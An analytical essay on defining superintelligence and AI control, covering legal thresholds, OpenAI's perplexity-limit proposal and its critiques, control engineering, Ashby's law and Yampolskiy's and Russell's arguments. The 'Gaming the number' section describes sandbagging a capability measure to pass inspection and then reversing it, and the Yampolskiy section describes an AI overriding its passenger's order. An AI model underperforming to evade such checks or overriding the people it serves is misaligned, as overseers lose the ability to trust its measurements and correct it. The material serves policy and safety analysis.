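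The distinction between competence and the ability to learn affects which definition a system meets. Good's definition is about competence, while the Legg-Hutter score rewards learning, because the agent starts out without knowing which environment it is in. Genewein and colleagues therefore warn that AIXI should be compared with a training method and not with a finished model, unless AIXI has had the same training data. A frozen model that outperformed every research field on today's problems would meet a definition based on competence but might do badly on a completely new kind of problem. A definition of superintelligence used to forecast scientific progress should probably require both abilities. Competence matters most when judging what a particular released system could do next week.

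### One agent or many services?

Drexler's main argument is that superhuman ability need not take the form of a single being with plans of its own, as Good's word "machine" and Bostrom's word "intellect" both suggest. A superhuman translation service, for example, might need deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its task ends once it has taken in a text and returned a translation. A large set of such services could cover design, research, medical diagnosis and security. General intelligence also requires the ability to acquire new skills, and in Drexler's account another service provides this by developing and testing new services on request. Together, the services could do theoretical physics and design their own successors without any of them being a general-purpose agent pursuing goals in the world.

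Some people object that a system of capable agents will act as a single agent, but Drexler considers the case for this extraordinarily weak. Services can compete or check each other's work, and a group of rational agents, such as a parliament, need not pursue a common goal.

This objection applies more to what readers infer from the definitions than to the definitions themselves. Bostrom's collective form and DeepMind's definition are both about performance, and Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. A pool of services that outperformed 30,000 experts would therefore qualify. So the existence of a superintelligence doesn't imply that there is something that wants to achieve a goal. Anyone who infers this needs a further premise, as does anyone who infers that superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

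The performance of a pool also can't be inferred from the performance of its parts. Suppose a project needs 20 services in succession, each superhuman at its own job, and each of the 19 hand-offs between them has an independent 95 percent chance of going well. The whole chain then succeeds only 38 percent of the time (0.95^19). This pool would count as superintelligent on a test made up of separate tasks, though human teams might do better on the project. DeepMind's standard of a single problem that occupies a whole research field is a better test because it includes the coordination.

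Drexler argued in 2019 that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value over services, but developers have since put great effort into agents that work alone for hours, so the demand for autonomy was stronger than that argument implied. Drexler could answer that an agent which ports a program to another language and then stops is still providing a service, and the services model allows for such agents. Drexler also accepted that services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that researchers needed to study when agent-like behaviour might emerge from a collection of services. The distinction between services and agents is therefore worth keeping in a definition, but we can't use it to predict which of the two we will get.

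### Superintelligence as a brand

Companies have also adopted the word "superintelligence". Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which was valued at 30 billion dollars in February 2025 without having a product. Meta set up an AI division called Meta Superintelligence Labs the same year. These names describe an ambition, but a company can easily apply the word to its products as well. If S's maker renamed its office assistant "S Superintelligence", it could defend the name by pointing out that S does arithmetic far better than any human, although a pocket calculator does too.

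"Superintelligence" can keep its technical meaning even though it now appears in brand names. A descriptive definition would have to cover those names, but an explication doesn't have to follow every use of a word, as the zoologists' definition of "fish" shows. Genewein and colleagues likewise exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's systems for playing Go and predicting the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. The drawback is that some readers will think a statement about superintelligence refers to a product they have used, and will find warnings about it absurd or promises about it already fulfilled.

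A technical writer can't prevent this but can reduce it by stating the comparison class, margin and breadth where "superintelligence" first appears. The same three details are enough to check an advertisement. S does at least as well as the best available specialist on 30 of 100 office tasks, but nobody has measured its margin on any of the 30 or compared it with an organisation. The product name "S Superintelligence" is therefore a false description under every definition from Good's to DeepMind's.

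## Writing a superintelligence threshold into a law or agreement

The academic definitions of superintelligence describe a finished system. Genewein and colleagues set the standard at outperforming a whole research field. A ban that took effect only once a machine had met that standard would come too late to prevent that machine from being built, so a law or agreement needs a definition that applies earlier.

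Someone must be able to check whether a binding definition covers a system before the system is built, or at the latest before it is released. The definition must also be hard to evade, since a company with billions of dollars at stake will pay people to find a way round it. And it must be neither too broad nor too narrow. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, from 2023, warned against applying the standards meant for superintelligence to much weaker technology. A ban on AI that outperforms people at *any* cognitive task would cover a pocket calculator, but if the ban applied only to AI that outperforms everyone at *every* cognitive task, it would miss a system that had overtaken us at all but one.

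Developers build a large language model in stages, and each stage allows a different check. Before training starts, an inspector can check how much computing power the developer plans to use. After pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, the inspector can measure how well it predicts. After reinforcement learning, the inspector can test what the model can do, and after release, anyone can see what it sells for and which workers it replaces. The early checks leave the most time to act but give the least information about the finished system. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that laws on advanced AI mostly assume that models become more capable through larger pretraining runs. That assumption fails when companies improve their models by letting them reason longer before answering.

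### A petition, a bill, a contract and an accord

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

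This wording states a comparison class, a margin and a breadth, but all three are open to argument. "All humans" might mean each person separately or everyone working together. "Development" is harder to apply, because it happens before there is a superintelligence to examine. Suppose two companies train identical models on identical data, and one says it is building superintelligence while the other says it is building an office assistant. If the ban depends on intention, only the first company breaks it, and that company can comply by describing its project differently. Neither company can know whether it is breaking the ban until training ends if the test is what the model can do. These problems matter little for a petition, because its signatories only need to agree on a direction. If a legislature adopted the text unchanged, the courts would have to define its terms.

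Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill deals with the timing problem by also outlawing systems that have listed "precursor" traits, which an inspector can look for in a system that is still far from superintelligent. This makes the ban broader, and *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that it would criminalise AI that people already use. Congress has not passed the bill.

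Which systems such a list covers depends on the traits it includes and how many of them a system must have. Suppose a list has five traits and S has two of them, writing software unaided and working for hours without supervision. If one trait is enough, S is illegal, even though it falls short of the best specialist on 70 of its 100 office tasks. If the law requires all five, S is legal, but so is a far more dangerous system that has four. A rule of "at least two" would cover S, but its maker could avoid the rule by programming S to ask for approval once an hour. Calling systems with these traits "precursors" also implies that they lead to superintelligence, and a bill's sponsors should have to argue for that prediction separately.

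The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, and it used a financial test for AGI. According to Keep the Future Human, leaked documents reportedly defined AGI as AI that generates 100 billion dollars in revenue for OpenAI. Other press reports gave the figure as profits, which is a much stricter condition because a company can have 100 billion dollars in revenue and still lose money.

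Either version would count a chatbot of modest ability as AGI if enough people paid for it, and exclude a far more capable system that its maker kept in the laboratory. The test is more reasonable as a way to divide money between two companies, because accountants can apply it and neither party has to win an argument about the nature of intelligence. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. For as long as the clause lasted, the panel would still have needed a standard for deciding whether a system was AGI.

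The White House uses the term most broadly. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay unchanged for now. A week after the 60 days ended on November 28, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI" and that people were still unsure what the new term meant.

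On the same day as the order, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on super intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

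If "super intelligence" is the government's name for AI, the term covers even spam filters. Such a broad meaning does little harm in a voluntary accord about audits, but it could do a lot in a prohibition, because a court reading a statute that bans "superintelligence" would find that the government used nearly the same word for software in every federal office. Anyone who drafts a binding text now has to define the word in the text rather than rely on common usage.

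### Perplexity

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that a discussion of perplexity as a measurement could help to fulfil the accord. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed the measurement on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman took this up in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

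A language model divides text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th one the probability *p*ᵢ just before seeing it, the log-perplexity is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and the perplexity is e^*L*. Engineers usually call *L* the loss. Here is an invented calculation for a scrap of computer code, "return a + b".

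| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| a | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| + | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| b | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| **Average (*L*)** | | **1.15** |

The perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

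Guessing the next symbol can be a measure of intelligence because, for example, following a proof helps a model predict its next line. Pachocki thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from training on this kind of prediction, and that the other techniques in AI development mainly make use of that intelligence.

OpenAI measures its models on internal code that it has kept out of their training, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the published values. The right-hand column gives the corresponding perplexities, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

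| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

The differences look tiny because they are averages per token. Over a 1,000-token program, an improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 adds up to 150, so the better model gives the whole program a probability about 10^65 times higher.

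### How a limit would work

Suppose the leading developers agree on a first limit of, say, 0.70. Each developer measures its models after pretraining. A model at 0.73 is within the limit, so its developer can proceed to reinforcement learning and release. No developer may go below 0.70 until researchers reach a stated milestone in understanding or monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once the milestone is met, the developers set a second limit, say 0.65, with its own milestone.

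This has several advantages as an early check. Developers routinely estimate the loss of a large training run from smaller ones, so they would often know in advance that a run would cross the threshold. Measuring loss requires no human baseline or list of tasks, and it gives a number on a continuous scale. It also improves on a cap on computing power, because loss reflects gains in training efficiency. If efficiency doubles each year, a fixed cap allows the equivalent of eight times as much computing power after three years.

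Nobody at OpenAI has said where the first limit should be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that Altman and Brockman don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. One reason nobody has given a number is uncertainty about which capabilities a given value would bring. Pachocki doesn't know which will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and suspects that today's tests may not cover them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, said after seeing the published curve that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. Another reason is that the number depends on things a loss curve doesn't measure. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and they leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence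 should exceed human intelligence.

Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about education technology, concluded that the essay was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is accurate about its effect so far, since a company could endorse both principles today and train whatever it liked. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees told early critics that Pachocki's post was not a specific proposal. Choosing a number may well be the easier part, since companies that measure themselves on private data would also need someone outside to confirm the result.

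The measure also doesn't match the principle it is supposed to serve. Altman and Brockman want to limit how smart AI becomes *relative to people*, and they would let the limits loosen as human abilities grow. But perplexity doesn't compare models with people. A model with a loss of 0.70 could be behind the experts, level with them or far ahead. Converting a loss into a lead over humans would require testing models with known losses against human baselines, which would bring back all the choices about comparison class, tasks and tools.

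### Gains after pretraining

Perplexity measures a model as it comes out of pretraining, so it leaves out whatever the developer does afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's own perplexity curve hardly moves between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from models that reason before answering. OpenAI concedes that such reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

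Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and argued against basing a limit on it alone. The table shows the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, where a higher score means a more capable model. The figures are from Kaplan's article, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

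| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their index scores are 15.5 points apart. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140. A more serious problem for the proposal is that a limit on loss can block a lower-scoring model and allow a higher-scoring one. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.88, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

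These examples come from a period when the gains were in later training. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and that the loss fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A limit on loss would have missed most of the progress from 2023 to 2025 but could have caught much of the progress in 2026. Drafters can't know in advance whether future gains will come from pretraining or later training.

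*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, correcting for differences in tokens. He then fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a scale that combines many benchmarks) from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52 percent as fast (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). At those rates, a 40-point gain would take almost six years under a cap instead of three.

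Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and adds that this slowdown might be worth having or even the right amount. The estimate may not apply to the leading closed models. It is also based on companies that were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would move money and staff to reinforcement learning, so progress from reinforcement learning would be faster than in Ivanov's data. Kaplan also expects this shift, and warns that it "may be a more dangerous path".

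### Comparing companies

Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and log-perplexity is an average per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity without making them better. If two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, so that −ln *p* adds up to 117 for each, the model that divides the passage into more tokens will have the lower log-perplexity.

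| | Tokens | Log-perplexity per token | Per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 130 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| Model B | 169 | 0.69 | 1.17 |

Model B appears to have reached the range in which Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, while model A is where GPT-4 was in 2023. Dividing by words or characters instead of tokens removes this difference. OpenAI employees said such an adjustment was not hard, and Ivanov made one.

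The test text is harder to standardise. Kaplan says that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not the loss values. One company's code may be more repetitive than the other's. Every developer could be tested on the same text, but if it were public, they could train on it. A secret text would need a custodian whom all the developers trust to keep it secret and who can run the test on their unreleased models.

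Even one company's curve may not be consistent. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the published values may not correct for this. The newer method produces somewhat fewer and longer tokens, so without a correction later models would look worse than they are, and part of the flat stretch would be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produces the shape of the whole curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would inflate their results on a test made of code. Ivanov's result was nearly the same for code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, so this objection seems weaker than the others.

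### Gaming the number

A developer under a limit has a reason to make its model score badly. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that may be very good at everything else gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity is then infinite on any text containing a Z, because −ln 0 is infinite.

An inspector would notice that, but a subtler change might pass. Suppose the next version of S has a log-perplexity of 0.66 and the limit is 0.70. The developer trains it to give semicolons a thousandth of the probability it otherwise would. If semicolons make up 1 percent of the test, its log-perplexity rises by 0.01 × ln 1000, or 0.07. The model now scores 0.73 and complies. After the inspection, the developer undoes the change with a little more training.

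Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI policy researcher, commented on Davidmanheim's post that perplexity is very easy to game in this way. Davidmanheim replied that deliberate sabotage is indeed trivial, but that most other plausible measures are easier to game. Both are partly right. Researchers trust perplexity because it is hard to make a model look better at predicting unseen text than it is. But a limit gives developers a reason to make a model look worse, and researchers have very little experience with perplexity when developers are trying to score badly. Capability tests have the same weakness, since a developer can train a model to fail them.

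Stein-Perlman objects more broadly to any threshold based on the capability of finished models. While companies wait below the limit, they keep learning how to train better models, so capability could jump when the limit rises or when someone outside the agreement steals the methods. Stein-Perlman would rather limit computing power.

### Several measures together

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than it may seem, because Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Altman and Brockman themselves call perplexity only OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Kaplan's alternative combines measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measure reflects Kaplan's aim of avoiding AI that improves itself without human oversight. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan also discusses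 outside evaluators embedded in the companies, and that neither OpenAI essay has an equivalent.

An agreement that uses several measures has to say how they combine. With illustrative limits of 0.88 for loss and 145 for the capability index, consider the same four OpenAI models. A rule that applies when a model passes *either* limit covers GPT-4.5 because of its loss and o3 because of its index, but neither is covered if a model has to pass *both*. The either-limit rule is harder to evade, because a developer has to stay within every limit at once. It is also broader, and each added measure brings more false alarms.

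Loss could then serve as an early warning. A developer would notify the inspectors if a planned training run was likely to cross the loss threshold, and they would test the model after pretraining and again after reinforcement learning. This scheme would not need a single number to define superintelligence, and the later tests could detect capabilities that the loss does not reflect.

### The wordings compared

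The table shows how each wording does on the four tests of a definition and whether it covers S. For illustration, assume that S has sales of 2 billion dollars a year and a log-perplexity of 0.74, against a limit of 0.70.

| Wording | Borderline cases | Evasion | Smuggling | Purpose | Covers S? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Leaves them open | Easy, by denying the intention | None in the definition | Suits a petition; an inspector could not use it | No |
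| Ban Act's precursor traits | Depend on how exactly the bill describes each trait | Possible, by removing a trait | "Precursor" assumes where the trait leads | Early prevention, with many false alarms | Possibly |
| Microsoft-OpenAI clause | Clear, once the parties choose revenue or profits | Possible, by not selling the system | A sales figure gets the name of an ability | Suits a contract about money; no use for safety | No |
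| Federal "super intelligence" | Few, because it covers all AI | Hard | "Super" praises every system | Promotion; useless for a prohibition | Yes |
| OpenAI's limit on perplexity | Clear, once there is a number and a shared test | Easy for a developer that wants to score badly | Treats prediction as intelligence | Suits an early alarm; too weak as the only limit | No |

The Statement comes closest to describing what its signatories fear, but nobody could enforce it as written. The dollar test and the perplexity limit are enforceable, or nearly so, but they measure something else. A statute can use both kinds of wording by stating the broad description as its purpose and letting an agency set measurable triggers. The agency would need authority to revise those triggers without new legislation, because AI now changes faster than computers did when the American export limit kept falling out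 of date.

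## Specifying what "control" means

Several texts that call for limits on superintelligence, such as the Statement on Superintelligence, give control as one reason. A claim about control is incomplete unless it specifies who controls what, for what purpose and how reliably.

The company's evidence that it controls S is that staff halted S in all 200 drills. The claim is that the company's staff (who) can determine whether S keeps running (what) in order to stop it (the end), and that they succeeded in all 200 attempts (how reliably). The claim may fail if any of these four parts changes. The three customers who lost their records had no way to halt S, and being able to stop S mid-task doesn't enable anyone to make it do the task well.

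The drills also don't show that halting is 100 percent reliable. If it failed 1.5 percent of the time, staff would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of 200 successes in a row (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05). To show with 95 percent confidence that halting works at least 99 percent of the time, they would need 299 drills without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the drills.

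*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) collects definitions of control from several fields. The definitions differ on the first three points and mostly leave out the fourth.

| Field | Who controls | What they control | Toward what end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | A commander | Part of the activities of subordinate organisations | Carrying out orders |
| Management | Managers at all levels | The people they supervise | Carrying out the intended strategy |
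| Engineering | A controller | An output, by changing an input | Making the output behave as desired |

The military definition describes authority, and the engineering definition describes ability. A commander whose radio is broken still has authority over a distant unit but can't steer it. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, argues that humans must keep "ultimate authority" over AI systems. That requirement establishes who may decide, but not whether a system will do what they decide. Psychologists also distinguish the control people have from the control they believe they have. Staff who have only pressed the stop button in drills may overestimate their control over S.

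### Controllability in engineering

Control engineers have the most exact concept. They describe a machine by its state, a list of *n* numbers that captures everything relevant about its present condition. In a linear system, the state changes from one step to the next according to

*x*[*t* + 1] = *A x*[*t*] + *B u*[*t*]

where *x* is the state and *u* is the input that the operator chooses. *A* is a grid of numbers (a matrix) that describes how the system develops by itself, and *B* describes how the input affects it. The system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite number of steps.

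UC Berkeley's *EECS 16B Summer 2020 Discussion 5C* (2020) derives a test for this. Suppose there is one input and the system starts at zero. After one step its state is *Bu*[0], so the operator can reach only multiples of *B*. After two steps it is *ABu*[0] + *Bu*[1], so the operator can reach any combination of *AB* and *B*. Each further step adds a column to the controllability matrix

*C* = [*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*^(*n*−1)*B*]

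We can stop after *n* steps because, by a theorem of algebra, any later column is a linear combination of the earlier ones. The system is controllable exactly when the rank of *C*, which is the number of linearly independent columns it has, is *n*.

UC Berkeley's example is a cart whose state is its position and velocity, and whose input is a force. Suppose the cart weighs 1 kilogram and each step lasts 1 second. Pushing the resting cart with a force of 1 newton for one second moves it half a metre and leaves it rolling at 1 metre per second, so *B* = (0.5, 1). In the next second it rolls another metre without slowing down, so *AB* = (1.5, 1). Neither column is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. For example, pushing it forward with 1 newton for one second and backward with 1 newton for the next moves it one metre and leaves it at rest.

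In a simple model of a heated room, the state consists of the outdoor temperature and the room temperature. The outdoor temperature is constant, and each hour the room temperature becomes 90 percent of its old value plus 10 percent of the outdoor temperature, plus whatever the heater adds. The heater affects only the room, so *B* = (0, 1) and *AB* = (0, 0.9). Since *AB* is a multiple of *B*, the rank is 1 and the system is not controllable. The operator can choose the room temperature but not the outdoor temperature. Chen's *Controllability and Observability*, a set of engineering slides, has a similar example with a three-part state, where the input never affects one part and the rank is 2.

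The rank can also be too low even when the input reaches every part. Lall's *Controllability and state transfer* describes two masses joined by a spring, where the only input is the tension between them. The operator can push the masses apart or pull them together but can't move their common centre of mass. Similarly, suppose S has a single "caution" setting, and raising it makes S both more accurate and slower. Staff then can't make S both accurate and fast.

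A system can be controllable in this sense and still be impossible to stop in time, because the definition puts no limit on the size of the input. Lall measures effort by adding the squares of the inputs. Moving the cart one metre in two seconds takes an effort of 1² + 1² = 2. With three seconds, we can push with half a newton, let the cart roll for a second and then push back with half a newton, for an effort of 0.5. A motor limited to half a newton can therefore make the trip in three seconds but not in two.

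For nonlinear systems, engineers can apply the rank test to a linear approximation. According to *Classical controllability*, full rank is then enough to establish controllability from a given point, but a system without full rank may be controllable too. A car can't slide sideways, for example, but a driver can move it sideways into a parking space by going back and forth.

Nobody can write down *A* and *B* for a large language model, so we can't calculate a rank for S. But we can specify which states we want to be able to reach, and from where. The drills show that staff can take S from running to halted. If the state also includes the customers' records, no input takes the system from "records destroyed" back to "records intact". A backup would make that possible, which would give the company more control in the engineers' sense without changing S.

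### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety concerns how many different responses a controller needs. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that if a controller responds in the same way to two different disturbances, the results will differ, so it can't keep the outcome constant.

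Suppose there are 12 possible disturbances and the controller has 4 responses. However we assign the responses, at least one must be used for 3 or more disturbances, which lead to at least 3 different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. To guarantee a single outcome, the controller would need 12 responses.

If we measure variety *V* by the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the division becomes a subtraction:

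*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses) − *K*

*K* stands for buffering, which absorbs disturbances without any response, as a thick wall absorbs changes in the weather. If buffering cuts the number of disturbances that matter from 12 to 6, a controller with 4 responses can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 2. People often state the law without *K*, as the rule that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this version and gives the example of a bacterium, which can only speed up or slow down its random movements but usually finds food and avoids poison.

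A supervisor who can only let S continue or halt it has two responses, so 12 kinds of fault lead to at least 6 outcomes. Adding "undo" and "send to a specialist" would lower the minimum to 3, but only if the supervisor uses them. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. A supervisor who has four responses but always lets S continue has an effective variety of one.

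The law gives a minimum number of outcomes, whether or not any of them is bad. All 6 might be harmless, or one might be a disaster. So anyone who uses the law to argue that people can't control a system more complex than themselves has to show that some of the remaining outcomes are unacceptable.

### Yampolskiy's four types

The things controlled in the discussion so far do not interpret orders, but an AI system can. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four types of control by how much the system interprets an order. In the paper's example, a passenger tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" The last column applies the same distinctions to S, after a manager tells it to clear out old records.

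| Type | What the car does | What S might do |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | Deletes everything with an old date |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder | Deletes old records after checking that nobody is using them |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop | Guesses that the manager wants to save space, and compresses the records |
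| Delegated | Stops at a gym without any order, because it believes a workout would do the passenger good | Reorganises the archive without being asked |

Explicit control is the closest to obedience, but it can be the most dangerous. S might have destroyed the three customers' records by doing exactly what someone told it. Aligned control avoids this if the system correctly guesses what the person wants. But if the passenger wanted to stop because they saw someone lying beside the road, a car that drives on to a rest stop serves them worse than one that pulls over.

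People often delegate tasks without giving up control. A patient who asks a surgeon to operate makes no decisions during the operation, but chose its purpose and could have refused it. Delegation seems to leave someone in control if they chose the goal, can find out how the task is going and can take it back. In his example of delegated control, Yampolskiy writes that the "AI is in control", so the passenger is not. The passenger never asked for a healthier life, so the first condition is not met, and "delegated" is a misleading word for what happened.

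If the passenger had told the car to look after their fitness and it chose to take them to the gym, whether they had control would depend on what it did when they said, "Not today, take me home." They would have control if it drove them home, even though the car had chosen the gym. If it drove to the gym anyway for the sake of their fitness, they would have lost control over the journey, however much good the workout did them.

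### Must people choose between control and safety?

Yampolskiy uses these types to argue that nobody can have both control and safety. The argument has three steps:

1. Either humans are in control of the AI, or the AI is in control.
2. If humans are in control, they may give mistaken or malicious orders, so the result is not safe.
3. If the AI is in control, humans are not.

The first step assumes that one side has complete control. In practice, people and machines can control different things, or each can have a veto. For example, a passenger can choose the destination of a car that refuses to drive into a pedestrian. Suppose that S's users give a harmful order once in 1,000 times, and that S refuses 95 percent of the harmful orders. Then, out of every 100,000 orders, S carries out only 5 harmful ones. If it also wrongly refuses 1 percent of the legitimate orders, its users still get what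 they asked for about 99 percent of the time. They have given up a little control for a large gain in safety.

The second step requires a strict definition of "safe". People in control might give a bad order, but this makes a system unsafe only if safety means no risk at all. Under that definition, no car or medicine is safe. If safety means an acceptable level of risk, human error makes a system unsafe only when the errors are too frequent or too harmful. Yampolskiy also describes a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe as "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". People can make mistakes with that program too, but those mistakes can't hurt anyone. The argument therefore depends on how much damage a bad order can do.

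Yampolskiy would accept this, because the argument is about the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Yampolskiy holds that safety cannot be partial when humanity's survival is at stake, which makes the argument considerably stronger. If S carries out 5 harmful orders in 100,000, it will carry out about 50 in a million. A company can tolerate 50 lost files, but it cannot tolerate even one catastrophe.

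The argument shows that control and safety can conflict, but not that one always excludes the other. It also shows that for very powerful systems even a small rate of human error may be too high. Yampolskiy makes control and safety hard to separate by defining the AI control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control". Finding out whether control brings safety requires a definition of control that doesn't already include safety.

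### The changing meaning of "AI control"

Older texts often use "control" for the whole problem of getting AI to do what people want. Yampolskiy collected dozens of definitions of the control problem and related terms, including one that describes AI control as "ensuring that AI systems try to do the right thing", with value alignment as one aspect of it. Most researchers would now call that whole task "alignment".

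Yampolskiy also divides methods of control into two kinds. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by restricting its environment or adding an off-switch. Motivational control is meant to give the system aims that make it unwilling to do harm.

The older usage also appears in Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would at some stage "take control". As a remedy, Russell proposes that machines should pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are, and should learn about them from human behaviour. He cites a result that such a machine has no incentive to prevent people from switching it off, and may have a positive incentive to let them.

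For example, suppose S is considering an action that has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If S lets the user decide, and the user always knows which case it is, the user will allow the good action and stop the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. S therefore serves its user best by letting the user decide whether to switch it off.

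The advantage of asking depends on S's uncertainty and the user's judgement. If S already knew that the action was good, it would gain nothing by asking. If the user judged wrongly 40 percent of the time, whether the action was good or bad, asking would be worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2, no more than going ahead without asking. In this account, people keep control because of what the machine is trying to do, so control results from alignment.

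The newer, narrower sense of "AI control" covers measures meant to work even if a system's aims are bad. A perfectly aligned system that nobody monitors counts as a complete success under the older definition but as uncontrolled under the newer one. Readers therefore need to know the date and definition behind a claim of "progress on AI control" before comparing it with other claims.

### Setting and achieving goals

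Chin and colleagues think that writers on AI risk have concentrated on the loss of control without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" and achieve them reliably, or "set and get goals" for short. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states.

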